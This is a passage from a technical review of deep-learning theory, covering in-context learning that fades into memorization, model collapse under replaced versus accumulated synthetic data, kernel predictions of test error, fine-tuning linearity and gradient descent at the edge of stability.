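$N$ is the amount of training and $D$ is the number of tasks in the pool. $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing strategy's loss is on the training tasks. $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is that strategy's extra complexity, which they estimated by compressing a program for each strategy together with the data it needs. A memorizing program must store the whole pool, so its complexity grows with $D$. Early in training, the complexity term outweighs the loss term and the network generalizes. The loss term grows with training and eventually outweighs the complexity term, which favors memorizing.

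They fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, using 80% of the combinations of pool size and training time and holding out the rest. They repeated the comparison for 72 combinations of task and settings, varying network width, prompt length and task dimension. The fit to the transformer's predictions averaged an $R^2$ of 0.97 in regression, an agreement of 0.92 in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns.

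This is stronger evidence than a good fit on a single task, but some of the agreement comes from the experimental design. Any task drawn from a finite pool has a best memorizing strategy and a best generalizing one, so it is less surprising that networks trained to predict well end up near one or the other. The more informative result is that the same formula predicts when they switch. However, its three constants depend on the task and the network, so only the form of the trade-off carried over. All the networks were small transformers with the same architecture, including a single attention head per layer.

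The number of training tasks also matters in later solvable models. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), raising it from 24 to 192 narrowed the gap between performance on training tasks and new tasks in both a kernel learner and a feature learner, so the effect of task diversity does not depend on feature learning. The kernel learner improved on new tasks but got worse on training tasks, while the feature learner mainly improved on new tasks. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new data rose during training when there were few tasks and fell steadily when there were many.

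*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyzes documents generated from a mixture of topics. Its solution first uses the context and later specializes in the training topics, and specialization starts later when there are more topics. The in-context strategy is the same add-one rule as in the urn task. Because the two tasks are similar, this agreement is weaker evidence of robustness than agreement with regression would be.

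### In-context learning that fades

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reported a similar late switch to memorizing in networks trained to classify an item after seeing labeled examples in the prompt. An earlier study of the same setup stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked. With much longer training, in-context learning faded and the networks relied on associations stored in their weights, even though the prompt always contained enough information to answer. The training loss kept falling throughout.

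Wurgaft and colleagues' formula accounts for this fading, and it also predicts when it should happen. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time of the switch:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^\beta}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time. In the urn task, the measured time did grow more than proportionally with the pool size. Seeing the switch with 512 urns took up to 10 million training steps, and the last two measured points came later than predicted.

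In the urn experiments, a one-layer transformer's generalizing strategy faded even though the network never forms induction heads on that task. Fading therefore does not require the loss of an induction head, although that may be how it happens in other networks.

After in-context learning fades, a model may still use the prompt along with what it has memorized. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. The strategy that eventually dominated still read the available labels from the prompt, but it used the weights to decide which label belonged to the item.

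*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) found that in-context learning faded on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The order reversed on a task that required fitting sine curves, where the network relied on its weights first and on the prompt later. A trade-off between loss and complexity can account for both results if reading the prompt is the simpler strategy for the characters and the more accurate one for the curves. But because this theory can explain either order, it needs a measure of complexity fixed in advance, such as Wurgaft and colleagues' compression estimate.

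Studies also disagree about whether generalization ever lasts. Raventós and colleagues found that, with a large enough pool, longer training brought the network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with large pools the network drifted slowly toward memorizing, although under their formula the switch can take arbitrarily long if the two strategies make nearly the same predictions.

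Gibson, Cui and Reddy offer a possible resolution in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026). They trained two-layer transformers on pools of Markov chains with ten symbols and traced the circuits involved. The network used an induction head to generalize and a different circuit to memorize. The memorizing circuit identified the chain from the prompt and then retrieved its stored probabilities.

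Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds. Below the first, the memorizing circuit forms first. Between the two, the network generalizes for a while and then memorizes. The length of that interval grew roughly as the inverse square of the distance to the second threshold, so halving the distance makes generalization last about four times as long. They think that above the second threshold the network cannot reliably store and retrieve the chains, so it keeps generalizing indefinitely. No finite experiment can confirm that generalization lasts indefinitely, but limited storage is a reason to expect it, and Wurgaft and colleagues' formula does not include that limit.

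### Shared assumptions and natural text

Nearly all the studies of fixed pools use transformers, their sequences are at most a few hundred symbols long, and they sample every task in the pool equally often during training. Web text, by contrast, has no list of tasks, and some tasks are much rarer than others. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "task diversity", the number of tasks in a pool and the variety of their types. Mixing types, such as linear and quadratic regression, also shortened the plateau early in training.

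Some tests on language models support the Bayesian explanation. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models prompts generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They could read the correct probabilities of the hidden states from the language models' internal activity, with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. The language models had not been trained on these sequences, so the result does not depend on a small artificial training set, though the prompts were artificial. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applied a Bayesian model related to Wurgaft and colleagues' to language models. In this Bayesian model, belief in a concept follows an S-shaped curve as the prompt gets longer.

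Tests of how models change during training fit the toy models less well. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, followed the open language models OLMo3 and Apertus through training. In one test, each prompt listed sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum whose answer was not 4. OLMo3's 32-billion-weight version answered 81% of these correctly after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable, and one more training step hardly changed its answers.

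Wurgaft and colleagues' formula predicts that a network switches from generalizing to memorizing once, but these models switched back and forth. Size also had opposite effects in toy networks and language models. Wider toy networks memorized more, whereas larger language models were more likely to follow a prompt that swapped the usual meanings of labels such as "positive" and "negative". But "memorizing" means different things in the two cases. A wide toy network can store its whole training pool, while a language model that ignores swapped labels is relying on the meanings it learned in training. A rule about size from one case therefore need not hold in the other.

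The induction-head explanation faces a similar problem, because in a Markov chain, copying what followed earlier matches is the correct strategy. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) introduces a task in which copying gives the wrong answer. Each prompt defines word endings for "small", "big", "one" and "many", shows three of the four possible combinations on invented words, and asks for the fourth. Copying the most similar example gets one ending right and the other wrong. Of 17 language models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one and three were in between. Model size did not determine the preference, since Pythia with 12 billion weights preferred the copied answer and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion did not.

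Yang and colleagues also blocked attention to different parts of the prompt in saved versions of OLMo-2-7B. Early in training, the most similar example had the most influence on the answer. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the word naming the requested value became more influential. Accuracy did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could not write the missing form unaided until about 3.6 trillion. As in Edelman and colleagues' work on Markov chains, the model used an inadequate strategy first. But when Yang and colleagues trained a model directly on the task, accuracy rose at the same time as the shift in influence or before it. The long delay was therefore a feature of training on general text, and it could not have appeared in a toy model trained only on the task.

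They then tested what kind of text would produce the change. A model with 1.7 billion weights kept copying after training on another billion tokens of natural passages that define a term and later use it. Training on synthetic documents in which endings were defined and then had to be supplied stopped the copying, and the model also learned to write the missing form. In a smaller model, they penalized the heads that favored copying. This cut those heads' attention to the copied ending almost to zero, but the model still never produced the correct answer.

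## When toy models disagree about model collapse

Most of the results so far appeared in several toy models, but model collapse disappeared from one toy model when researchers changed a single assumption. Model collapse is the degradation of models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. It became a practical worry once AI-written text began to spread across the web, because developers train new language models largely on web text.

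### Replacing the data

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) distinguishes two stages of collapse. In the early stage, a model loses the rare events in the tails of the data. In the late stage, its output has little in common with the original data and often varies much less.

One explanation of model collapse uses two toy models. The first is a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Each generation draws $M$ samples, and the next generation uses the frequencies in those samples as its probabilities. If $M$ is large, an outcome with a probability of $1/M$ is missing from the sample about 37% of the time, and once it is missing it can never return. Eventually only one outcome remains.

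In the second toy model, each generation fits a Gaussian distribution to its data and draws the next generation's data from it. With 100 samples per generation, the typical variance shrinks by about 1% each time, falling to about 36% of its original value after 100 generations. The average squared distance between the fitted mean and the true mean grows without limit, by 1% of the original variance per generation.

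Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia text. The model then generated continuations of the same passages, and each later generation trained on the continuations from the one before. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Penalizing repetition made the later models worse. They saw similar effects in mixtures of Gaussians and in variational autoencoders, which generate images from a short list of numbers. They called the process universal among generative models that train on the output of earlier generations.

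The agreement among models as different as a list of probabilities, a Gaussian distribution and a language model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first two, the toy models, share an assumption about the data. The general setup mixes original data, the previous generation's data and the new model's output, and for the mathematics Shumailov and colleagues set the first two shares to zero. (The article first printed the wrong pair of shares, which an *Author Correction* (2025) fixed.) Each generation's synthetic data therefore replaced everything before it. In the article's diagram of the web, however, new data joins the old. In one of the language-model experiments, keeping a random 10% of the original data left only minor degradation.

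### Letting the data accumulate

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the old data. They started from a linear regression model in which Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already derived collapse under replacement. There are $d$ inputs, $T$ examples per generation and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, and $T$ is larger than $d + 1$. The first generation fits real data, and its test error, leaving out the noise in new labels, is

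$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}.$$

The model then labels the same $T$ inputs for the next generation, with fresh noise. Let $u_n$ be the shift in the fitted weights that generation $n$'s label noise would cause if the model trained on those labels alone. The $u_n$ are independent, and each adds $E_1$ to the error.

Under replacement, generation $n$ trains only on labels from generation $n-1$, so its weights are $w_n = w_{n-1} + u_n$. The shifts $u_n$ add up, and the error after $n$ generations is $nE_1$.

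Under accumulation, generation $n$ trains on $n$ datasets with the same inputs, so its weights are the average of what each dataset would give by itself. The first $n-1$ datasets average to $w_{n-1}$, and the new one gives $w_{n-1} + u_n$. Therefore

$$w_n = \frac{(n-1)\,w_{n-1} + w_{n-1} + u_n}{n} = w_{n-1} + \frac{u_n}{n}.$$

Dividing a shift by $n$ divides its contribution to the squared error by $n^2$, so

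$$E_n = E_1\left(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots + \frac1{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1 \approx 1.645\,E_1.$$

With $d = 100$, $T = 1101$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the first generation's error is 0.1. After ten generations, it is 1.0 under replacement and 0.155 under accumulation.

Accumulation both keeps the old data and enlarges the training set. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a third procedure, suggested by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, in which generation $n$ trains on $n$ fresh datasets, all from generation $n-1$, and discards everything older. Averaging over $n$ datasets divides the new contribution to the error by $n$ instead of $n^2$, and the sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ grows slowly but without bound.

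| Training data for generation $n$ | $n=1$ | $n=2$ | $n=10$ | $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Replacement with a growing dataset | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Accumulation | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.155 | 0.163 |
| As many examples as accumulation, all real | 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |

*Test error in linear regression with 100 inputs and 1,101 examples per generation.*

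More data slows the growth of the error, but only keeping the old data stops it.

### Experiments on three kinds of network

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained transformers with 9 to 125 million weights on TinyStories. The smallest had a loss of 1.82 on real data. By the fourth generation, its loss was 2.39 under replacement, 2.18 under replacement with a growing dataset and 1.74 under accumulation, the same order as in linear regression. If the models favored their most likely words when generating text, the loss was 5.82 under replacement and 1.75 under accumulation.

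The loss under accumulation fell, which the linear theory does not predict. These models saw each story only once, so a larger dataset also meant more training steps, which probably explains the improvement. Language models wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data here were only the fixed data that the first generation learned from.

The second experiment used a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. Its error stayed roughly constant over eight generations under accumulation. Under replacement, nearly all the increase in error came in the first generation trained on synthetic data, whereas in linear regression the error grew steadily.

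Variational autoencoders trained on photographs of faces fit the theory least well. When each generation's data replaced the previous data, the models eventually produced a single face. Accumulating the data slowed the damage, but the error kept rising and details such as glasses became rare. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues in which a different image generator deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated. Collapse in that experiment seemed to occur only when each generation added twice as much synthetic data as already existed, whereas the linear model adds the same amount every time.

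### Why the disagreement was informative

This disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement because Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the linear model, the inputs and the noise, and changed only what happened to old data. That change must explain why the error grows forever in one case and levels off in the other. Because the error does not keep growing when old data is not replaced, Lehtinen's disconfirmation rule does not apply.

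Other things equal, the error still grows without limit under replacement, where each generation trains only on the previous generation's output. Whether real training data are replaced this way is an empirical question. New web pages do not delete the old ones, so accumulation is closer to how training data develop. Adding more toy models that assumed replacement would never have raised this question.

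Researchers have since tested the robustness of accumulation too. Some commentators doubted that the bound of 1.645 would hold outside linear regression, but *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) showed that it holds across a large family of statistical models. This is the sort of general theorem that Räz recommended seeking. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) studies repeated maximum-likelihood fitting, which chooses the model that makes the training data most probable. It proves that every generation can stay close to the truth even as the share of real data shrinks to zero, provided that the number of samples grows slightly with the number of generations and the family of models meets certain regularity conditions. Accumulation does not prevent collapse without such conditions, as *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026)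 notes.

Results also vary when each round includes fresh real data. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews settings where a small proportion of synthetic data did serious damage, others where researchers avoided collapse completely, and some where synthetic data helped. In one simulation from *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the distribution remained stable when 90% of each round's data were fresh.

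### A small share of synthetic data

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) mixed real and synthetic data once instead of following a model through many generations. They asked whether more data would still reduce the error.

In their linear model, real labels come from one teacher and synthetic labels from another, and $c^2$ is the average squared difference between the two teachers' outputs. Let $s$ be the synthetic share of $N$ training examples. With plenty of data, the fitted weights are the average of the two teachers' weights in the proportions $1-s$ and $s$. They miss the true weights by $s$ times the difference between the teachers, so the error is approximately

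$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + s^2c^2.$$

The first term vanishes as $N$ grows, but the second does not. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore conclude that collapse can occur even when only 1% of the training data is synthetic, meaning that larger datasets stop improving the model. Giving the synthetic examples less weight does not solve the problem, since with enough data their best weight is close to zero.

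The size of this floor also matters. With $c^2 = 1$, classed as very low quality, a 1% share of synthetic data gives a floor of 0.0001. With 100 inputs and a noise variance of 1, the ordinary error stays above that floor until the dataset reaches a million examples. A 10% share raises the floor to 0.01, which the ordinary error reaches at 10,000 examples.

Dohmatob and colleagues derived the same plateau for a random-feature model without a nonlinear function. Linear regression is a special case of that model, so the two derivations count as nearly one result. Their experiments add more evidence. On handwritten digits, two-layer networks with all their weights trained also stopped improving as the synthetic share rose. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights learned more slowly from a mixture of simple stories and an earlier model's imitations of them. Dohmatob and colleagues expected an eventual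 plateau there but did not observe one.

In their linear model, real and synthetic inputs have exactly the same distribution, so an input gives no information about whether its label came from the wrong teacher. This limitation may not apply to language models, because synthetic text often differs in style from human text and a large language model might learn to treat the two differently.

Dohmatob and colleagues' result is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues'. In the linear regression table, the tenth generation under accumulation has 11,010 examples and an error of 0.155. The error would be 0.009 with the same number of real examples, and 0.1 if all the synthetic data were discarded. Accumulation therefore keeps the error from growing forever, but the added synthetic data still increase it in this model. Unlimited growth in error over generations depends on replacing the old data,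 but the failure of more data to help does not.

### Eight meanings of "collapse"

The two groups of researchers could both be right because they defined collapse differently. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions across 28 papers. Some count any rise in average error as collapse, while others require the rise to be catastrophic or unbounded. Others concern changes in the shape of the data, such as vanishing variance, lost tails or invented content. Another is a change in the scaling law. Schaeffer was also an author of the accumulation paper, so the review is not neutral, but its examples are easy to check.

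In one example, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who trained it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same figure as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Shumailov and colleagues' Gaussian model has a similar mismatch. They defined collapse as the loss of tails and of resemblance to the original data, but proved that the average distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the mean wandering, not from the variance shrinking. The error of Shumailov and colleagues' language models did not grow without limit either, but rose and then settled 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model.

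Whether a toy model shows collapse can also depend on whether one looks at the average of many runs or at a single run. In the Gaussian model, the variance averaged over many runs never changes, because a few runs with very large variances offset the many in which the variance shrinks toward zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that averages are therefore a poor guide for developers of language models, who typically care about the outcome of one sequence of models.

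Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic or unlimited growth in average error is unlikely for models trained on accumulating web data. They expect some loss of tails, though its speed and extent are unknown, and think scaling laws may change. They also consider how long total collapse, where every sample is the same, takes in the list-of-outcomes model. The expected number of generations is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. With a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse approaching.

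That argument holds much better for common events than for rare ones. Under replacement, an outcome expected to appear once in the whole dataset still has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation, however large the dataset is. Schaeffer and colleagues note that lost tails can disproportionately harm marginalized groups, and that researchers have not connected such losses to the way data propagate. The accumulation theorems bound the average error, so they do not settle whether accumulating data prevents these losses.

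In a middle case between replacement and accumulation, data pile up but a developer has the resources to train on only a sample of them. *Collapse or Thrive* compares all three cases in Gaussian estimation, kernel density estimation (which places a small bump of probability on each data point), and language models. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the loss in the middle case appears to stabilize, although as of early 2025 nobody had proved that it must.

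### Synthetic text in real training data

Measurements of the web support the assumption of accumulation. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses 5.1 million pages to estimate the share with AI-generated or AI-edited text, correcting for AI detector errors. The share rose from almost nothing before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026, and has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The remaining pages are still there, so synthetic text has been added to human text without replacing it. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked.

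A share of 24% would put Dohmatob and colleagues' floor at about $0.06c^2$, so the damage would depend almost entirely on the quality of the synthetic text. That calculation treats pages as training examples, but developers do not train on a random sample of the web.

Developers also add synthetic text to training data on purpose. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text made for training a family of language models, the largest of which trained on 17 trillion tokens in total. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens came from rephrasing web text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that mixing rephrased text into web data improved benchmark scores by 4.7 to 5.2 points, far more than the variation between training runs. It also found that original web text remained essential for common sense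 and variety of language.

These gains do not refute the toy models, because the synthetic data are different. In linear regression, each generation of the model produces labels that contain only what it learned from earlier data, plus noise. A rephrased document starts from a real one, and the model that rewrites it may have learned from much more text than the model being trained. Both studies also use only one round of synthetic data, so they cannot show what happens when each new model is trained on the output of the last.

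In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues continued pretraining language models on successive rounds of generated text. Accuracy fell consistently when a high share of the training text was synthetic, and realistic filtering of the synthetic text only partly reduced the drop.

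## How predictions from toy models fare in real networks

Agreement among toy models cannot show what real networks do, but researchers can test the models' predictions by training real networks and measuring them. They have done this especially closely for the kernel formula for test error and for an account of what gradient descent does when its steps are not tiny.

### Predicting test error from a kernel

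The kernel formula requires the kernel's true eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, which nobody knows for photographs. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested a shortcut from 1978, generalized cross-validation, which needs only the training data. Let $\mu_i$ be the eigenvalues of the table of similarity scores between the $N$ training examples, and $\delta$ the ridge penalty. Kernel regression leaves a fraction $\delta/(\delta+\mu_i)$ of each pattern in the labels unfitted. If $u$ is the average of these fractions, then

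$$\text{test error} \approx \frac{\text{training error}}{u^2}, \qquad u = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{\delta}{\delta+\mu_i}.$$

A flexible model fits most patterns in its labels, whether or not they are real, so its training error is misleadingly low. Dividing the training error by $u^2$ corrects for this. If half of the fractions are 0.1 and half are 0.5, $u$ is 0.3, and a training error of 0.01 gives a predicted test error of about 0.11. *The Eigenlearning Framework* contains the same relation, with $\delta/(N\kappa)$ in place of $u$, so the two are versions of one theory.

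Wei and colleagues built kernels from the gradients of ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, most of them pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They ran kernel regression on five image datasets, varying the penalty and the amount of data. Over 90% of the predicted errors were within 0.09 of the measured error, in both absolute and relative terms. Predicted and measured error had a correlation of 0.979 to 0.999 on every dataset. An estimate that used the eigenvalues but ignored how well they matched the target had correlations as low as 0.08, and one based on the size of the fitted weights had negative correlations throughout.

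Their proof that the shortcut works assumes a property of large random tables that mathematicians have established for Gaussian inputs. Nobody can check this property directly for photographs, so the accurate predictions are evidence that the assumption does little harm here. The test was of kernel regression, however, and not of a network's own training. The two give different results:

| Images and network | Fine-tuned network | Kernel regression | Linear fit to the last layer |
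|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 10 categories, ResNet-18 | 4.3% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
| Photographs in 100 categories, ResNet-34 | 15.9% | 19.0% | 33.9% |
| 102 kinds of flower, ResNet-50 | 5.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| 101 kinds of food, ResNet-101 | 15.3% | 21.3% | 33.7% |

*Share of test images that each method classified wrongly.*

Kernel regression did much better than a linear fit to the last layer, but it made 19% to 56% more errors than fine-tuning the network.

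*The Eigenlearning Framework* compares its formula with networks that had four hidden layers of 500 neurons and were trained to separate two classes of handwritten digits or small photographs. The predicted test errors matched those of both the networks and kernel regression, and in one experiment they remained accurate for networks only 20 neurons wide. These tests were small. As evidence that the formula holds at a larger scale, the paper cites results from Wei and colleagues, but those are for kernel regression, so neither study tests large trained networks.

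The formula also accounts for a 2020 finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that a network stopped after a fixed number of steps performs about equally well whatever the size of its training set, unless the set is small enough for the network to have fitted it completely. In kernel regression, a large penalty acts like a short training time of about $N/\delta$. When the penalty dominates the formula's equation for $\kappa$, the equation reduces to $\kappa \approx \delta/N$, the inverse of that training time. The error then depends on the training time and not separately on the amount of data. The predicted curves have the same shape as those of a ResNet, but their values can't be compared because the ResNet was trained on photographs and the kernel on handwritten digits.

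### Where networks outperform their kernels

Wei and colleagues' best kernels came from networks that had already learned useful features. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) used kernels from untrained networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in realistic computer-generated images, then compared it with two kernels: the network's own kernel before training and the kernel of an infinitely wide version of the network. They scaled the network's weights so that all three would become identical at infinite width. For all three, the share of wrong answers fell as a power of the number of training images.

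| Model | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Infinitely wide kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Network's own starting kernel | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

They then varied the real network's settings. The exponent was 0.276 for a network a quarter as wide and 0.279 for one 16 times as wide. It was 0.333 with a learning rate three times higher and 0.262 with one ten times lower. Removing momentum, using all the data at every step, or training without early stopping gave exponents between 0.292 and 0.310. The infinitely wide kernel's exponent never exceeded 0.219. Because this robustness analysis was done on the real network, its result doesn't rely on an idealized model of that network.

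Much of the gap arises because the network's kernel changes during training. Vyas and colleagues extracted kernels from networks trained on between 1,000 and about a million images, and used each kernel to fit 500 new examples. Kernels from networks trained on more images performed better. In a realistic setting, the kernel also kept improving through most of training, whereas earlier studies had suggested that it settles after a few passes through the data. Vyas and colleagues do not claim that these results hold for all datasets and architectures. In their experiments, kernel theory described what a network could do with a given set of features but not how the network learned better ones.

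### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning should therefore suit kernel theory well, because it starts from a network that already has useful features. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 14 language tasks. The test required that each step change the output by about as much as the first-order approximation predicts, and that the gradients stay close to their values before fine-tuning.

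Malladi and colleagues found that kernel regression performed well only when they phrased the task as filling in a blank, such as by following a film review with "It was" and having the model choose between "great" and "terrible". A pretrained model already does this fairly well, so its initial errors are small. Since each weight update is proportional to the error, the weights hardly move. This doesn't apply to a model that has to learn a new, randomly initialized output layer, because its initial errors are large. Malladi and colleagues prove that this mechanism can produce kernel behavior, assuming that an infinitely wide pretrained model would solve the task perfectly.

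Later work supports a weaker version of linearity. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning, but mostly in size rather than direction. If the whole kernel grows by some factor, the model learns every component faster but in the same order, and without a regularization penalty it reaches the same final fit. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a similar finding by Ren and Sutherland, that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable.

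Fine-tuning is not automatically linear, though. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) made it more nearly linear by penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, using LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. On a task that involves judging whether sentences are grammatical, a penalty of strength 10 reduced the distance between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linearization from 1.47 to 1.12. Accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 79.6%, but a penalty of strength 50 reduced it to 74.6%.

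The effect was less regular on a film-review sentiment task, where a penalty of 10 reduced the distance from 2.79 to 2.30 but a very weak penalty of 0.1 increased it to 3.40. So the linearized model is a reasonable approximation for some fine-tuning, and its accuracy depends on the task, the prompt and the training settings.

### Gradient descent at the edge of stability

Deep linear networks and linearized networks share the assumption that training steps are infinitely small. Real steps can overshoot. On a loss of $\tfrac12\rho w^2$, a parabola with curvature $\rho$, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

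$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\rho)\,w_t.$$

The weight converges to the minimum only if $1-\eta\rho$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, which requires the curvature $\rho$ to be less than $2/\eta$. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the weight by $-0.9$, and after 50 steps about 0.5% of it is left. At a curvature of 21, the factor is $-1.1$, and after 50 steps the weight is 117 times its starting size.

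A network's sharpness is the curvature of its loss in the most steeply curved direction. Simon and colleagues describe experiments from 2021 in which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three architectures on small photographs, using the whole training set at every step. The sharpness rose gradually to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then hovered at or just above that value, a regime called the edge of stability. As the parabola predicts, halving the learning rate doubles the sharpness at which the plateau occurs. But the parabola does not explain why the sharpness rises to the limit, or why training does not diverge once it gets there.

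**Why sharpness rises.** A linearized network with squared loss has a bowl-shaped loss of fixed curvature, so its sharpness cannot rise. Theorists have proved that deep linear networks do become sharper. In the network $f = w_2w_1x$ with loss $\tfrac12(s-w_2w_1)^2$, the output's sensitivity to each weight equals the size of the other weight, so growing weights add curvature to the loss. If $s = 1$ and the two weights start out equal and near zero, the sharpness falls from about 1 to 0.5 as the product $w_2w_1$ rises to 0.5, then climbs to 2 as the product approaches 1. According to Simon and colleagues, nobody has yet explained rising sharpness quantitatively in realistic nonlinear networks.

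The same network shows how step size can affect which solution training finds. Any pair of weights whose product is 1 fits the data exactly, with sharpness $w_1^2+w_2^2$. The sharpness is 2 for the weights 1 and 1, and 4.25 for the weights 2 and 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.5, the stability limit is 4, so gradient descent can settle at the first solution but not the second. Infinitely small steps could reach either one, depending on the starting weights.

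**Why sharpness stops rising.** A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so explaining the plateau requires a third-order model, in which curvature changes from place to place. Damian and colleagues developed a general account of this kind in 2022. In a simplified version, let $x$ be the position along the most curved direction and $y$ the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. The loss is

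$$L(x,y) = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac2\eta + y\right)x^2 - \beta y,$$

where the last term, with $\beta$ positive, represents the general tendency for sharpness to rise. One step of gradient descent gives

$$x \to -(1+\eta y)\,x, \qquad y \to y + \eta\left(\beta - \tfrac12x^2\right).$$

When the sharpness is above the limit, $y$ is positive and the oscillations in $x$ grow. Once $x^2$ exceeds $2\beta$, they push $y$ down. Below the limit, the oscillations shrink and the sharpness starts to rise again. This cycle resembles Volterra's predator-prey model, and the same averaging argument applies. Over a complete cycle, $\ln x^2$ returns to its starting value, so $y$ averages approximately zero and the sharpness averages approximately $2/\eta$. Since $y$ also returns to its starting value, $x^2$ averages $2\beta$.

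**The averaged path.** Cohen and colleagues used a similar calculation in 2025 to describe whole training runs. They separated the path of the weights into a smooth average $\bar w$ and oscillations around it. With one unstable direction, the average follows

$$\frac{d\bar w}{dt} = -\nabla L(\bar w) - \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla\rho(\bar w),$$

where $\rho$ is the sharpness and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the oscillations. Before the sharpness reaches $2/\eta$, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the equation describes ordinary training with infinitely small steps. After that, $\sigma^2$ takes whatever value keeps the sharpness at the limit. In the two-variable model above, that value is $2\beta$.

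Simon and colleagues report that equations of this kind closely match the measured paths of the weights in realistic networks under several training rules. This is a harder test than predicting the height of the plateau, because the equations have to describe how the weights move throughout training. These results apply to training on the full dataset at every step. Comparable results for the small random batches that practitioners use exist only in more specialized settings. It also remains an open question how the pressure toward lower curvature affects a network's features and its performance on new data.

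For full-batch training, researchers have measured what the small-step assumption leaves out and found a correction term for it, which settles the doubt about the assumption in that setting.

### What direct measurement replaces

Levins needed robustness analysis because ecologists could not measure most of what a faithful model would require. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that supported the work of Simon and colleagues, Jamie Simon similarly contrasts deep learning with neuroscience, where researchers can write down many models but can measure little of the brain. Researchers can measure everything inside a neural network, and they can retrain it with one setting changed.

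If researchers can train a network many times, they can measure a result directly, and agreement among toy models then adds little evidence for it. Vyas and colleagues' training runs revealed an omission that all kernel models with fixed features share.

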